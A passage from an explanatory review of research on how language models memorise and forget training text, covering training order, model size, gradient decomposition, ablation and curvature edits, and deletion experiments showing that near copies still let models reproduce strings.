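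They then scored the documents at 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 steps raised log-probability by 0.084 per token at their peak, but 21% of this remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 had a peak effect of 0.022, of which 82% remained. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018 per token. As the learning rate fell to zero, the updates shrank, but the model also had less time left to forget the documents.

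The two effects did not cancel exactly. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rose with later insertion by about 0.008, roughly a third of the average effect. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the true peaks were probably higher and the shares retained lower. Banaei and colleagues warn that a different learning-rate schedule might not produce the same balance. When they repeated Ai2's post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, but the documents with the largest effects afterwards were often not the ones with the largest effects before.

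The four studies differ in what they compare, how often the model met the text and how they measure memory.

| Study | Positions compared | Copies | Measure | Result for late text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues (Pythia) | Batches across the whole run | Many strings also occur elsewhere in the run | Exact match of 32 tokens | No visible difference |
| Wei and colleagues | Halves and quarters of a run | Up to 256, all within one period | Loss, choices between answers and generated text | Remembered better |
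| *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* | Cooldown and earlier training | Fewer in total for cooldown text | Likelihood and extraction | More extractable |
| Banaei and colleagues | Points within the final stage | One | Change in log-probability compared with a twin | Nearly the same at the end |

These results are compatible. A string with copies throughout the data has no single position, so a test dominated by such strings will show little effect of order. When Wei and colleagues confined all the copies to the first quarter, no later copies could reinforce what the model had memorised. In a final stage with a falling learning rate, early strings get stronger updates, which can offset the greater forgetting that follows. Pythia's learning rate also fell, along a cosine curve, so the same offset could have hidden some forgetting there.

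Putting sensitive text early should therefore help only if the model isn't trained on it again later. Even a careful search of the training data may not guarantee this, since a later near copy could refresh much of the same text. It is also unclear how much of the advantage of late text comes from the model having less time to forget it, because none of these studies varied the learning-rate schedule while keeping the position of each text fixed.

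### Do larger models forget more?

Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models forget less during training, whereas *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that forgetting increases with size. The second study uses an unusual definition of forgetting, which counts a string as "newly forgotten" if any smaller model had memorised it but the larger model has not. This compares separate models, so the larger model may never have memorised the string.

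The study counts a string as memorised if the model's output contains more than half of the short token sequences in the true continuation. For sequences of ten tokens, the share of strings "newly forgotten" rises from 0% in the model with 70 million weights to 20% in the one with 12 billion. The smallest model's share is 0% by definition, because the family has no smaller model to compare it with. Each larger model is compared with a longer list of smaller ones, which alone can make the share rise.

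For example, suppose every model has memorised the same 80 strings, and each of 40 borderline strings has an independent one-in-four chance of passing the test in each model. With one smaller model, about 90 strings pass, and about 8% of those fail in the next model. With seven smaller models, about 115 strings pass in at least one of them, and about 23% of those fail in the next model. The share that fails nearly triples even though all the models memorise equally well.

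The sample is also small. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 strings, and even for sequences of five tokens, the larger models had memorised only about 3%, or roughly 30 strings. If the 20% is a share of the strings that smaller models had memorised, it could be a handful of strings.

The earlier comparisons of Pythia models showed that the largest can complete most of the strings that smaller ones can. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that models of neighbouring sizes usually share more than 70% of their memorised strings. The overlap was only 43% between the models with 160 and 410 million weights, but Prashanth and colleagues had left the smaller model out of their study because its results were anomalous and might reflect an error in the data.

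Larger models memorise less per weight. The largest Pythia model has about 170 times as many weights as the smallest but only 4.5 times as many extractable strings. Zhang and colleagues also found that memorisation per weight declines, but this doesn't mean that larger models lose more of what they learn.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of size more cleanly, by training their models on the same text with the same random assignment of copies. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model remembered more than the 1-billion-weight one on every type of test, and it began to show memory at fewer copies. These results don't distinguish stronger initial learning from slower forgetting. Lesci and colleagues still provide the better evidence on changes over time, since they measured larger lasting effects in larger Pythia models. Eichin and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In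 their analysis, the steady forgetting caused by further training and weight decay in the lower parts of the model weakens as models grow.

Larger models may yield more extractable strings partly because they are better at combining near copies, as well as at remembering exact ones. This could explain part of the rapid growth in recollected strings. Wei and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing popular and little-known books, assuming that web pages discuss the popular ones more. The smaller model remembered passages from both about equally well, while the larger model did slightly better on the popular books.

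## What happens in the weights when a string is kept or overwritten

Repetition, position and model size all affect how long a model keeps a string, and they all act through a long series of small changes to the weights. Each change lowers, raises or barely affects the model's loss on a given string. Eichin and colleagues measured how much each source of change contributes, and used the results to explain why a model needs many copies of some strings to keep them and only a few of others.

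### Dividing up a change in loss

When a model trains with Adam, each step subtracts several updates from the weights. Every sequence in the batch contributes one, the gradients of recent steps contribute another, and weight decay contributes the last. The change in the model's loss on a string $x$ is the sum of the influences of these updates. For an update $u$, the influence is

$$I = -\|\Phi(x)\| \times \|u\| \times \cos(\Phi(x), u).$$

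$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the string, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Its length is the string's sensitivity, or how strongly the loss changes when the weights move. The second factor is the size of the update. The cosine compares the two directions. It is 1 if the update lowers the string's loss as directly as possible, −1 if the update raises the loss as directly as possible, and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. Because the gradient is averaged over the whole path, the influences add up exactly to the change in loss.

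Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of its loss on some string is always (3, 4). The sensitivity is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The model first trains on the string itself with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. The second weight's recent gradients have been so large that it barely moves, and Adam subtracts an update of (0.05, 0) from the weights. This update has size 0.05 and a cosine of 0.6 with the gradient, so the loss on the string changes by $-5 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 = -0.15$.

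The next step trains on other text, with an update of (0, −0.0375). Subtracting it raises the second weight. The cosine is −0.8, so the loss on the string changes by $-5 \times 0.0375 \times (-0.8) = +0.15$ and returns to its starting value. The first weight keeps its new value, so lowering the second weight back again would reduce the loss by the same 0.15. This is one way a small change to the weights could bring back a string that a model has stopped reproducing. A third update of (0.04, −0.03) is as large as the first but has a cosine of zero, so it changes both weights without changing the loss on the string.

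### Which updates help and which do harm

Eichin and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models trained without near-duplicates, mainly the one with 1 billion weights. They chose 32 recited strings (at least six copies in the training data) and 32 recollected ones (at most five), leaving out program code and repetitive text. They also chose two control groups of 32 strings each that the finished model failed to reproduce, one with at least six copies and the other with at most five.

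Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimiser's record of past gradients, so the researchers could not analyse the original training steps. They simulated one step from each of 33 checkpoints, using a batch from the end of the training data with the chosen strings added. They estimated how Adam would have rescaled the gradients and left out the contribution of recent steps. The results therefore show how training on a string at that point would affect it, rather than what happened in the original run.

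The memorised strings had higher self-alignment than the controls. Self-alignment is the cosine between a string's gradient and the update from training on that string. It is well below 1 for all the groups because Adam's rescaling turns the update away from the gradient. For most of training, it was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited strings, about 0.25 for recollected strings and about 0.18 for the controls. An update of a given size therefore reduced the loss more on a memorised string. Recited strings also had the highest sensitivity, although their own updates were the smallest.

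Updates from other training text affected the two kinds of memorised string differently. The cosine between these updates and recited strings was positive up to step 128, turned negative by step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. For recollected strings and both control groups, it stayed around zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other text constantly overwrites recited strings, so the model needs repeated copies to restore them, while recollected strings depend on directions in the weights that other text hardly disturbs. Weight decay also worked against recited strings throughout training, but its effect on recollected strings approached zero in the second half.

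But repetition could cause this opposition as well as overcome it. Many copies of a string pull the weights further towards it than the rest of the data would, and training on other text then pulls them back. The controls with six or more copies didn't meet the same opposition, which counts against this explanation. However, strings with six copies and strings with six thousand both count as duplicated, so the recited strings may have had many more copies than their controls.

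A lack of interference does not fully explain recollected strings, because the rare controls were also free of interference and the model still could not reproduce them. It may help a rare string to last, but something else must first bring the string close to being extractable.

Competition between updates may also explain part of the advantage of larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that in a small model, updates from frequent tasks undo what the model learned from a rare one before the next example arrives, whereas a larger model keeps part of it and builds on it. When the researchers supplied the same number of examples in larger groups spaced further apart, the model learned the task less well. The proposal agrees with Eichin and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models forget less, although it concerns learning tasks rather than retaining exact strings.

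### How early memorised strings stand out

In the 1-billion-weight model, the loss on recited strings diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected strings did so by step 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of the run. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised strings, almost twice the share for the controls. Exact reproduction came later for many of them, because a single wrong token fails the test.

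Eichin and colleagues take this as evidence that much memorisation happens very early. But for recollected strings, the early separation probably has another cause. The model made about one and a half passes through its data, so a string with five copies would appear seven or eight times in the whole run. If the order was random, there is about a 5% chance that it had appeared at all by step 1,000. A recited string would need roughly 370 copies to be expected to appear once by step 256. Some recited strings have that many copies, but for the others, near copies or ordinary predictability must account for the early separation.

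The selection of strings makes such a difference likely. The researchers chose the memorised strings because the finished model reproduced them, and the controls because it didn't. If predictable strings are easier to memorise, the memorised group will contain more of them, and the model's loss on that group will fall sooner, even before it trains on any of those strings.

Eichin and colleagues also compared the timing with the model's progress on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They report accuracy levelling off at about step 10,000 in one part of the paper and about step 5,000 in another. The strings had begun to separate from the controls before either point, and the researchers conclude that memorisation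 happens during or even before basic generalisation.

The claim that memorisation and grammar learning overlap is well supported, but the evidence that memorisation comes first is weak. That evidence compares the start of memorisation with the point at which grammar scores level off, and by then the model has been learning grammar for some time. The early drop in loss on memorised strings may also come partly from learning the grammar and common phrases they contain.

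The decomposition carries some information that loss alone lacks. At step 10,000, a simple classifier based on loss correctly sorted 84.4% of the 128 strings into memorised and not memorised. Adding the measures of alignment, sensitivity and update size raised this to 90.6%, or about eight more strings. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. These are small samples from one family of models, and the researchers could not reproduce the published exact match for some strings they had counted as memorised.

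### Adding new strings to old checkpoints

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained Pythia on strings it could not have seen before, to distinguish between what the model learned from them and what it could already predict. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages, news, papers, code and novels published after the Pile was compiled, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with it. Starting from Pythia checkpoints, they trained one copy of the model on the original data plus the passages, and another on the original data alone. They measured memorisation by the longest stretch of a passage that the model could reproduce exactly from any of a range of prompts taken from that passage.

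One exposure was not enough for the model to memorise a passage. The researchers placed the passage in a single batch and followed the model for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because Adam keeps applying part of each gradient in later steps. Even at the peak, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced only about 12 tokens when the batch held 128 sequences, and about five if the passage's tokens had been shuffled before training. These conditions favoured memorisation, because the learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that stage and the passage made up one part in 128 of the batch. In an original Pythia batch, it would have made up less than one part in 9,000.

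Models can reproduce strings that seem to occur only once or twice in the training data. Of the strings the 6.9-billion-weight model had memorised, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole collection. Huang and colleagues examined the other 6% by hand. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and a fifth had variants with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest followed a regular sequence or combined common patterns. These findings are further evidence that many recollected strings depend on near copies.

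Huang and colleagues found that repeated passages were easier to memorise, and that later checkpoints memorised more of them. They compared checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, inserting a passage once every 50,000 or 10,000 training sequences. For each model size, they used the same learning rate at all three checkpoints, so the difference between checkpoints can't come from larger updates. The 2.8-billion-weight model reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than the 160-million-weight model did after 40.

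Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, found that how strongly a model remembers individual tokens doesn't depend on how far its training has progressed. The two results may be compatible because they come from different measures. A better model predicts more of a passage without memory of it, so the same amount of added memory can complete a longer exact match. If one model needs to remember 20 tokens in a 40-token stretch and a better one needs to remember only 10, the better one will reproduce the stretch sooner, even if both remember each token equally well.

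This can't be the whole explanation, because later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of the shuffled passages, which have almost no grammar to help. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may learn a general way to store arbitrary text by training on web addresses, identifiers and similar strings. Shuffled passages were still harder to memorise than the originals at every checkpoint except step 10,000 of the 2.8-billion-weight model. If recall only required a distinctive prompt to label the passage, the shuffled versions should have been easier.

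### How recall uses ordinary language ability

Huang and colleagues then tested which parts of a prompt affect each memorised token. They ran the model on the prompt but replaced its internal state at one position and layer with the state from an unrelated text. If the next token changed, it had depended on the original state.

One example is the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". The model's prediction of "thank" depended on its state at the name "Dursley", but its prediction of "much" depended only on the words just before it. The Stanford AI Lab reports that the model also produced this ending when the prompt called the family Weasley or Slytherin, or changed their house number. The model seems to respond to a combination of features that several prompts can produce. It then predicts some of the remaining words as it would in any other sentence.

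A second experiment tested whether producing a memorised passage requires weights that were trained on it. Each layer of a Pythia model has two main parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The researchers took the information entering one of these parts in a model that had memorised a passage, and gave it to the same part in the twin that had never trained on the passage. If the twin then produced the memorised token, that part did not need weights trained on the passage.

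They did this with 160-million-weight models and about 2,000 memorised tokens. The twin already predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly, so the researchers excluded those. For most layers, more than half of the successes from copying a part's output also occurred when the twin computed that output itself. The share was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, which suggests that training on the passages had changed these lower layers most.

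The experiment is good evidence that recall uses parts of the model that also process ordinary text. It gives less support to the paper's broader doubt that verbatim memory depends on specific weights, because the twin's weights were enough in only just over half of cases. Replacing the information at one layer could also produce only the next token or two, not a whole passage.

### What happens when researchers remove part of a model

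Removing weights tests more directly what recall requires. Eichin and colleagues ranked Pythia's weights by how much each had helped the 64 memorised strings in the simulated steps, then set the highest-ranked to zero. With information from just the first 2,000 steps, they could find weights that the finished model needed for recall. With information from later steps, they could get the same effect by removing far fewer weights. In a separate test, they removed attention heads one at a time.

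In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) instead tried to remove as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text, and only then tested the model on memorised strings. The table shows the main results.

| Study | Part removed | Memorised strings still reproduced | Effect on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues, Pythia-1B | About 1 in 50,000 weights | None of 64 | Loss changes by less than 0.1 |
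| Eichin and colleagues, Pythia-1B | One attention head in the first layer | 6 of 64 | Loss rises by about 0.25 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 attention heads | 473 of 5,540 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text falls from 10.08 to 9.16 |

These results show that recall needs the removed parts, but not that those parts store the strings. Recall would also fail without an attention head that only carries information to the place where the model stores a string. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes such a division, in which attention heads identify the sequence and MLPs hold the memories. The single-head result did not appear in Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights or more, so larger models probably spread the work across several heads.

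Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose a different set of heads when they tried to preserve performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing this set also greatly reduced recall, so they conclude that memory is distributed across attention. Removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's heads at random, as many as in the table, also reduced recall but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 147, so the choice of heads matters for preserving the model's other abilities. The test covers only the kind of text used to choose the heads, though, and the model may have lost abilities that neither benchmark measures.

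Exact reproduction is also easier to disrupt than average prediction. If damage lowers a model's chance of getting each of 32 tokens right from 99% to 90%, its chance of completing the string falls from about 72% to 3%. A better comparison would use text that the model predicts just as confidently without having memorised it, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they lack this comparison.

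A model that fails to complete a string may still store the information. Huang and colleagues tested three published methods of removing memorised text from a small GPT-Neo model, using about 1,000 variations of each prompt. With two of the methods, the share of strings the model could still complete for 50 tokens rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the best variations. Some variations included up to 20 tokens of the missing text, which makes completion easier, but the model still supplied the rest.

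Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that one earlier study linked memorisation to a head in the lower layers, while another suppressed it by switching off attention in the highest ones. Eichin and colleagues found the strongest self-alignment in the lower layers and in the MLPs. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) suggests a possible reconciliation, in which early layers prepare the information for exact recall and later ones turn it into output. Removing either would then stop the string from appearing.

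### Separating recitation from reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked throughout the weights for directions that matter for few texts. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised string, some directions have high curvature, because a small move along them stops the model from continuing the string correctly and the loss rises sharply. But these directions differ from string to string.

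Suppose each of 1,000 strings depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that string and zero for the others. All the strings also use one shared direction, with a curvature of 1 for each. Averaged over all the strings, the curvature is 1 in the shared direction and only 0.1 in each private one. A direction with low average curvature can therefore be vital to a few strings and irrelevant to the rest.

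The full curvature of a large model is far too expensive to compute, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded how its inputs vary together and how the gradients at its output vary together. They then wrote the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ is one of the main directions in which the inputs vary, $u_i$ is one for the gradients, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount of that combination in the matrix. If $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measure how much the inputs and gradients vary in those directions, the estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the combinations with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, they did this for the MLPs in three layers out of 32, which they had chosen by testing different layers on memorised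 passages.

Before the curvature edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages and 99.9% of a set of historical quotations. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. A rival method uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. After that method was applied, the model still completed 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations, which were not among the training examples. The curvature edit therefore seems to act on something that many memorised strings have in common. But a simpler edit, which drops the smallest components of each matrix without estimating curvature, did about as well on this model (3.0% and 17.5%). The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-weight model, which still completed 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

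The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions where the prompt contained the answer. It kept 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it reasoned exactly as before and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The edit damaged recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, much less than recall of rare ones, such as the head of a company.

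This ordering could partly reflect how strict each test is. A model can choose the right option in a reasoning test even if its probabilities have shifted, whereas one wrong digit makes an arithmetic answer wrong. As a second kind of evidence, Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic problems, like memorised passages, activate the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text does. They leave open whether the model has memorised the sums or uses precise mechanisms that few other tasks need.

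### Shared and separable at the same time

Huang and colleagues argue that verbatim memory will be very hard to isolate, while Merullo and colleagues removed much of it and left reasoning almost intact. The two findings concern different levels of detail. The experiments with twins suggest that a single MLP can process both a memorised passage and ordinary text. That MLP can still contain some directions that matter more for the passage, though ordinary text activates them too. At the input to one MLP, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature only 23% more strongly than ordinary text did.

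The separation is also incomplete in practice. The curvature edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8 and damaged arithmetic and factual recall. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, calls the method heavy-handed. The researchers do not claim in their paper to have erased the strings, and they warn that further training may bring them back.

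How easily a string can be separated from the rest of what a model has learned depends partly on its content. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In one version, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and remove the neurons (individual units of the MLPs) responsible for memorisation. Removing memory of the random tokens did little harm to the model's predictions on new stories, but removing memory of the natural text did more. This fits the results with shuffled passages, because a natural story shares words and grammar with everything else the model has learned. Tests that rely on canaries may therefore make memory look easier to remove than it is.

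Ghosal and colleagues also changed the training procedure to keep the two apart. They gave each repeated text its own set of neurons, which were active only when the model trained on that text, so that other text could not overwrite them. The remaining neurons learned from all the text. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the dedicated neurons removed more than half of the model's advantage on repeated stories over new ones, and its predictions on new text were no worse than a normally trained model's. The rest remained in the shared neurons.

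## Exact completions of text the model was not trained on

Researchers can delete text from the training data and train the model again, instead of removing a memory from the weights. Liu and colleagues did this with lists of up to 175,813 strings and found that deleting every exact copy often makes no difference to the output.

### Deleting the strings and starting again

Researchers trained four models with GPT-2's basic design on the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 25. Then they deleted the strings that a model had completed and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the remaining text.

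The exact filter deletes a passage only if all 50 tokens match a string on the list. The stricter filters slide a 50-token window along the training text and delete the window if it shares 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with any string on the list. The table shows the proportion of the original strings that the new models still completed.

| Weights | Strings the first model completed | Exact filter | 20-token filter | 10-token filter | 5-token filter |
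|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The 5-token filter also removed about 31% of all the training text, including a lot of unrelated material. That loss probably explains little of the drop, because the 10-token filter removed only 1.6% of the text and had already brought the share down to 2.6% in the 1.6-billion-weight model.

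The amount of deleted text also gives a rough idea of how common near copies are. The exact filter removed about 0.05% of the tokens, or 17 million. If the strings on the 1.6-billion-weight model's list are all different, the filter removed about two copies of each on average. The 20-token filter removed about 12 times as much text, so for many of these strings, the model had probably trained on far more near copies than exact ones.

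Longer strings gave similar results. With 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, the 1.6-billion-weight model completed 88,803 strings. Its replacement still completed 43% of them after exact deletion. The share fell to 14% when the researchers deleted every passage that shared 50 consecutive tokens with a listed string, and to 0.8% with the 10-token filter.

The 40% figure probably understates how well the new models did, because Liu and colleagues chose strings that one particular model had completed. A second model trained on the full text would also miss some of them, as other checkpoints of the same model do. The researchers trained the 1.6-billion-weight model five times on the text left by the exact filter, and each run completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the strings. The second run completed 82% of the strings that the first run had completed, and all five runs completed only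 56% of them. If two models trained on the full text varied by a similar amount, the second might complete around 80% of the list, and the 40% should be compared with that rather than with 100%.

This experiment is little evidence that larger models have more extractable strings because they are better at combining near copies. After exact deletion, the 2.8-billion-weight model completed about twice as many strings as the smallest model, but its original list was also more than twice as long. The comparison isn't conclusive, because each model had its own list and the larger models' lists may contain harder strings.

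### What the new models could still complete

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining completions to near copies, shorter overlaps that the filter missed, and simple patterns. They found no examples of what they call creative generalisation.

They picked six of the remaining strings at random, two for each filter except the strictest, and searched the whole training set for passages within 20 token edits of each one. They found near copies of all six. The search took too much computation to repeat for many strings, so the evidence for the rest comes from reading examples and indirect measures.

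One of the six begins "The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution reads" and then quotes the amendment. The exact filter deleted this combination of introduction and quotation but left the amendment on every page that introduces it differently, so the new model could learn the wording from those pages. The same can happen with any famous text, because an exact filter treats a quotation with a different introduction as a different string.

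The 20-token filter closes that loophole but does not remove templates whose fixed parts are shorter than 20 tokens. One website begins its pages with "A selection of articles related to", followed by the topic, another stock phrase and the topic again. The model needs to learn only the stock phrases, because it can copy the topic from the prompt. In a random sample of 20 strings that remained after the 10-token filter, nine came from pages of presentation slides that give a title and then repeat it at the start of a transcript. Prashanth and colleagues' narrow definition of reconstructed strings may not cover templates like these.

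After the 5-token filter, most of the sampled strings were alphabets, dates, numbered headings or multiplication tables. A few required more than a counting rule. Given the first US president's term and part of the second's, the new model supplied the names and dates up to James Madison. In a list of states where a plant grows, it continued in alphabetical order but correctly left out Hawaii and Idaho. The model seems to have combined a familiar format with facts that other pages state in different words. These completions are hardly creative, but they are not clearly near copies or simple patterns either.

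To measure how the mix changed, Liu and colleagues checked whether two models trained on other text completed the same strings, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, judge which strings were patterns. All three measures suggested that stricter filters left a higher proportion of patterns. But agreement between models is weak evidence that a string follows a pattern, because several models can memorise a common string from different training data. One of the researchers' examples is a widely shared paragraph with scrambled spelling, which claims that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter. GPT-2 completed it exactly as their models did, although no general rule predicts how each word is scrambled.

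Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned models on corrupted versions of a recent text until the models could complete the original, even though none of the versions shared a long run of tokens with it.

### The same test on OLMo

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion test with a model of 1.5 billion weights and more than six times as much training text. They used the step-90,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B to find the 1,000 strings. To remove a string, they replaced every training sequence containing it with a sequence from Ai2's unused data. The new model had the same starting weights as the original and trained on the same batches, apart from these replacements and the changes for nine other experiments in the same run. They also searched the text for those experiments to make sure it didn't put any of the deleted strings back.

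The paper gives the new model's success rate as 74.4% in one place and above 60% in another. Both figures are well above the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. The longer run probably included more near copies, and many of the strings were software licences and other standard notices that exist in many variants.

The deletions changed about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the training text. If each training sequence was 4,096 tokens long, the usual length for OLMo 2, the researchers replaced about 270,000 sequences, an average of 270 for each string. A few extremely common notices could account for most of these replacements. Still, the figure suggests that the strings in this test were, on average, repeated much more often than those Liu and colleagues deleted.

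Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested both models at different points in training. The original model completed a substantial share of the strings throughout, but it completed the most at step 90,000, the checkpoint they had used to choose the strings. It therefore failed on some of the strings at other times, despite training on all of them. Some of the new model's failures may also be due to ordinary changes in which strings a model can complete during training, rather than to the deletion.

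The other nine experiments may complicate this result. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no sign that their experiments affected one another, but their method of checking was not suitable for the deletion test. All the experiments together changed only 1.8% of the training text, so they are unlikely to explain how the model completed most of the strings.

### How much a near copy contributes

Deletion experiments show that near copies of a text can be enough for a model to complete it exactly, but not how much each near copy adds. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this by further training four finished models, with between 1 and 3 billion weights, on data that included artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of each. They then used membership inference to test how well the models remembered the original passages, and compared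 the results with those for models trained on different numbers of exact copies.

The exact duplicate equivalent, $\rho$, measures how much an altered version of a passage adds to memorisation, as a fraction of what an exact copy adds. Suppose a model remembers a passage as well after training on the original and nine altered versions as it would after training on seven exact copies. The nine altered versions then had the same effect as six exact copies, so each has a $\rho$ of $6/9$, or about 0.67.

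| Change to each altered version | Exact duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |

The first two rows give ranges across models, and the others are for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights. Replacing tokens does so little damage partly because the original token can remain the most common continuation across the versions. If each version replaces a different random tenth of the tokens, about 90% of the versions keep the original token at any given position. If each replaces half, about half of the versions still keep it, while the replacements differ from one version to the next. However, each version gives the model less of the right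 context for predicting the original token.

The scattered pieces had almost half the effect of exact copies, even though the model never trained on them together. Membership inference can detect better predictions within each piece without showing whether the model has learned to continue from one piece to the next. The effect was considerably larger when the pieces stayed in order with only a few random tokens between them, so the model did learn something about how they fit together.

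The models' memorization depended mostly on shared wording rather than shared meaning. Near copies with words replaced by plausible alternatives led to only slightly more memorization than near copies with random tokens in their place, and paraphrases helped mainly because they repeated some of the original tokens. A model can therefore complete a passage from near copies without having learned their shared meaning.

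However, the training data always included the original passage, so these experiments don't show that near copies alone would have been enough. They also rely mainly on membership inference rather than exact completion. Shilov and colleagues report a similar contribution from near copies when testing whether greedy decoding approximately reproduced the original text. Together with the deletion experiments, this makes it likely that near copies affect exact completions too.

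They also counted near copies in SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies within ten edits. If each near copy still counts as 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy at such large numbers, as in the experiment, these would have the same effect as 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near copy with no more than four tokens replaced. About 10% had as many near copies as exact ones.

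This affects how we should read studies that sort strings by their number of exact copies. A string with five exact copies and five near copies that each count for 0.65 would have the equivalent of about eight exact copies. Prashanth and colleagues would still call it recollected, although eight is above their threshold of six for recited strings.

Whether a completion counts as memorisation also depends on what counts as training on a string. Cooper and colleagues include near copies of training text in the training data, because the model has seen the content despite small differences in tokens or syntax. By that definition, many of the strings a model could still complete after their exact copies were deleted were still in the data, so completing them can count as memorisation. This definition is reasonable for deciding whether a model can leak a passage. It is less helpful for tracing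 a string through training, because near copies can enable a model to complete the string before it first sees the exact text.

### Could the model already have trained on the string?

The timing of some early completions also points to near copies or patterns. If a string occurs $m$ times at random points in a training run, the chance that the model has trained on it at least once after a fraction $f$ of the run is

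$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

| Occurrences in the full run | Chance of at least one in the first 1% | Chance of at least one in the first 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 27% |
| 12 | 11% | 52% |
| 50 | 39% | 95% |
| 270 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

OLMo had reproduced half of its final set of extractable strings at least once by 6% of the way through training. Any conclusion from applying the formula to this figure is an inference, not a published result, and depends on how many copies of each string were in the training data. Suppose the final set contained 1,000 strings, of which 200 occurred only once in the data. The model would have trained on about 12 of those 200 by the 6% point. If the 500 strings reproduced by then included 100 of the single-occurrence strings, the model must have completed at least 88 of them before training on them. If they included only 12, it could have trained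 on all 12 before reproducing them.

If every string in the final set had five copies, the model would have trained on only about 27% of the set by then, too few to account for the half it reproduced. With 12 copies each, it would have trained on slightly more than half. Nobody seems to have published copy counts for the OLMo strings, but most of Pythia's extractable strings have at least six copies, and the deletions in OLMo-2-1B suggest an average in the hundreds for that sample. The half that OLMo reproduced early could therefore be mostly heavily repeated text.

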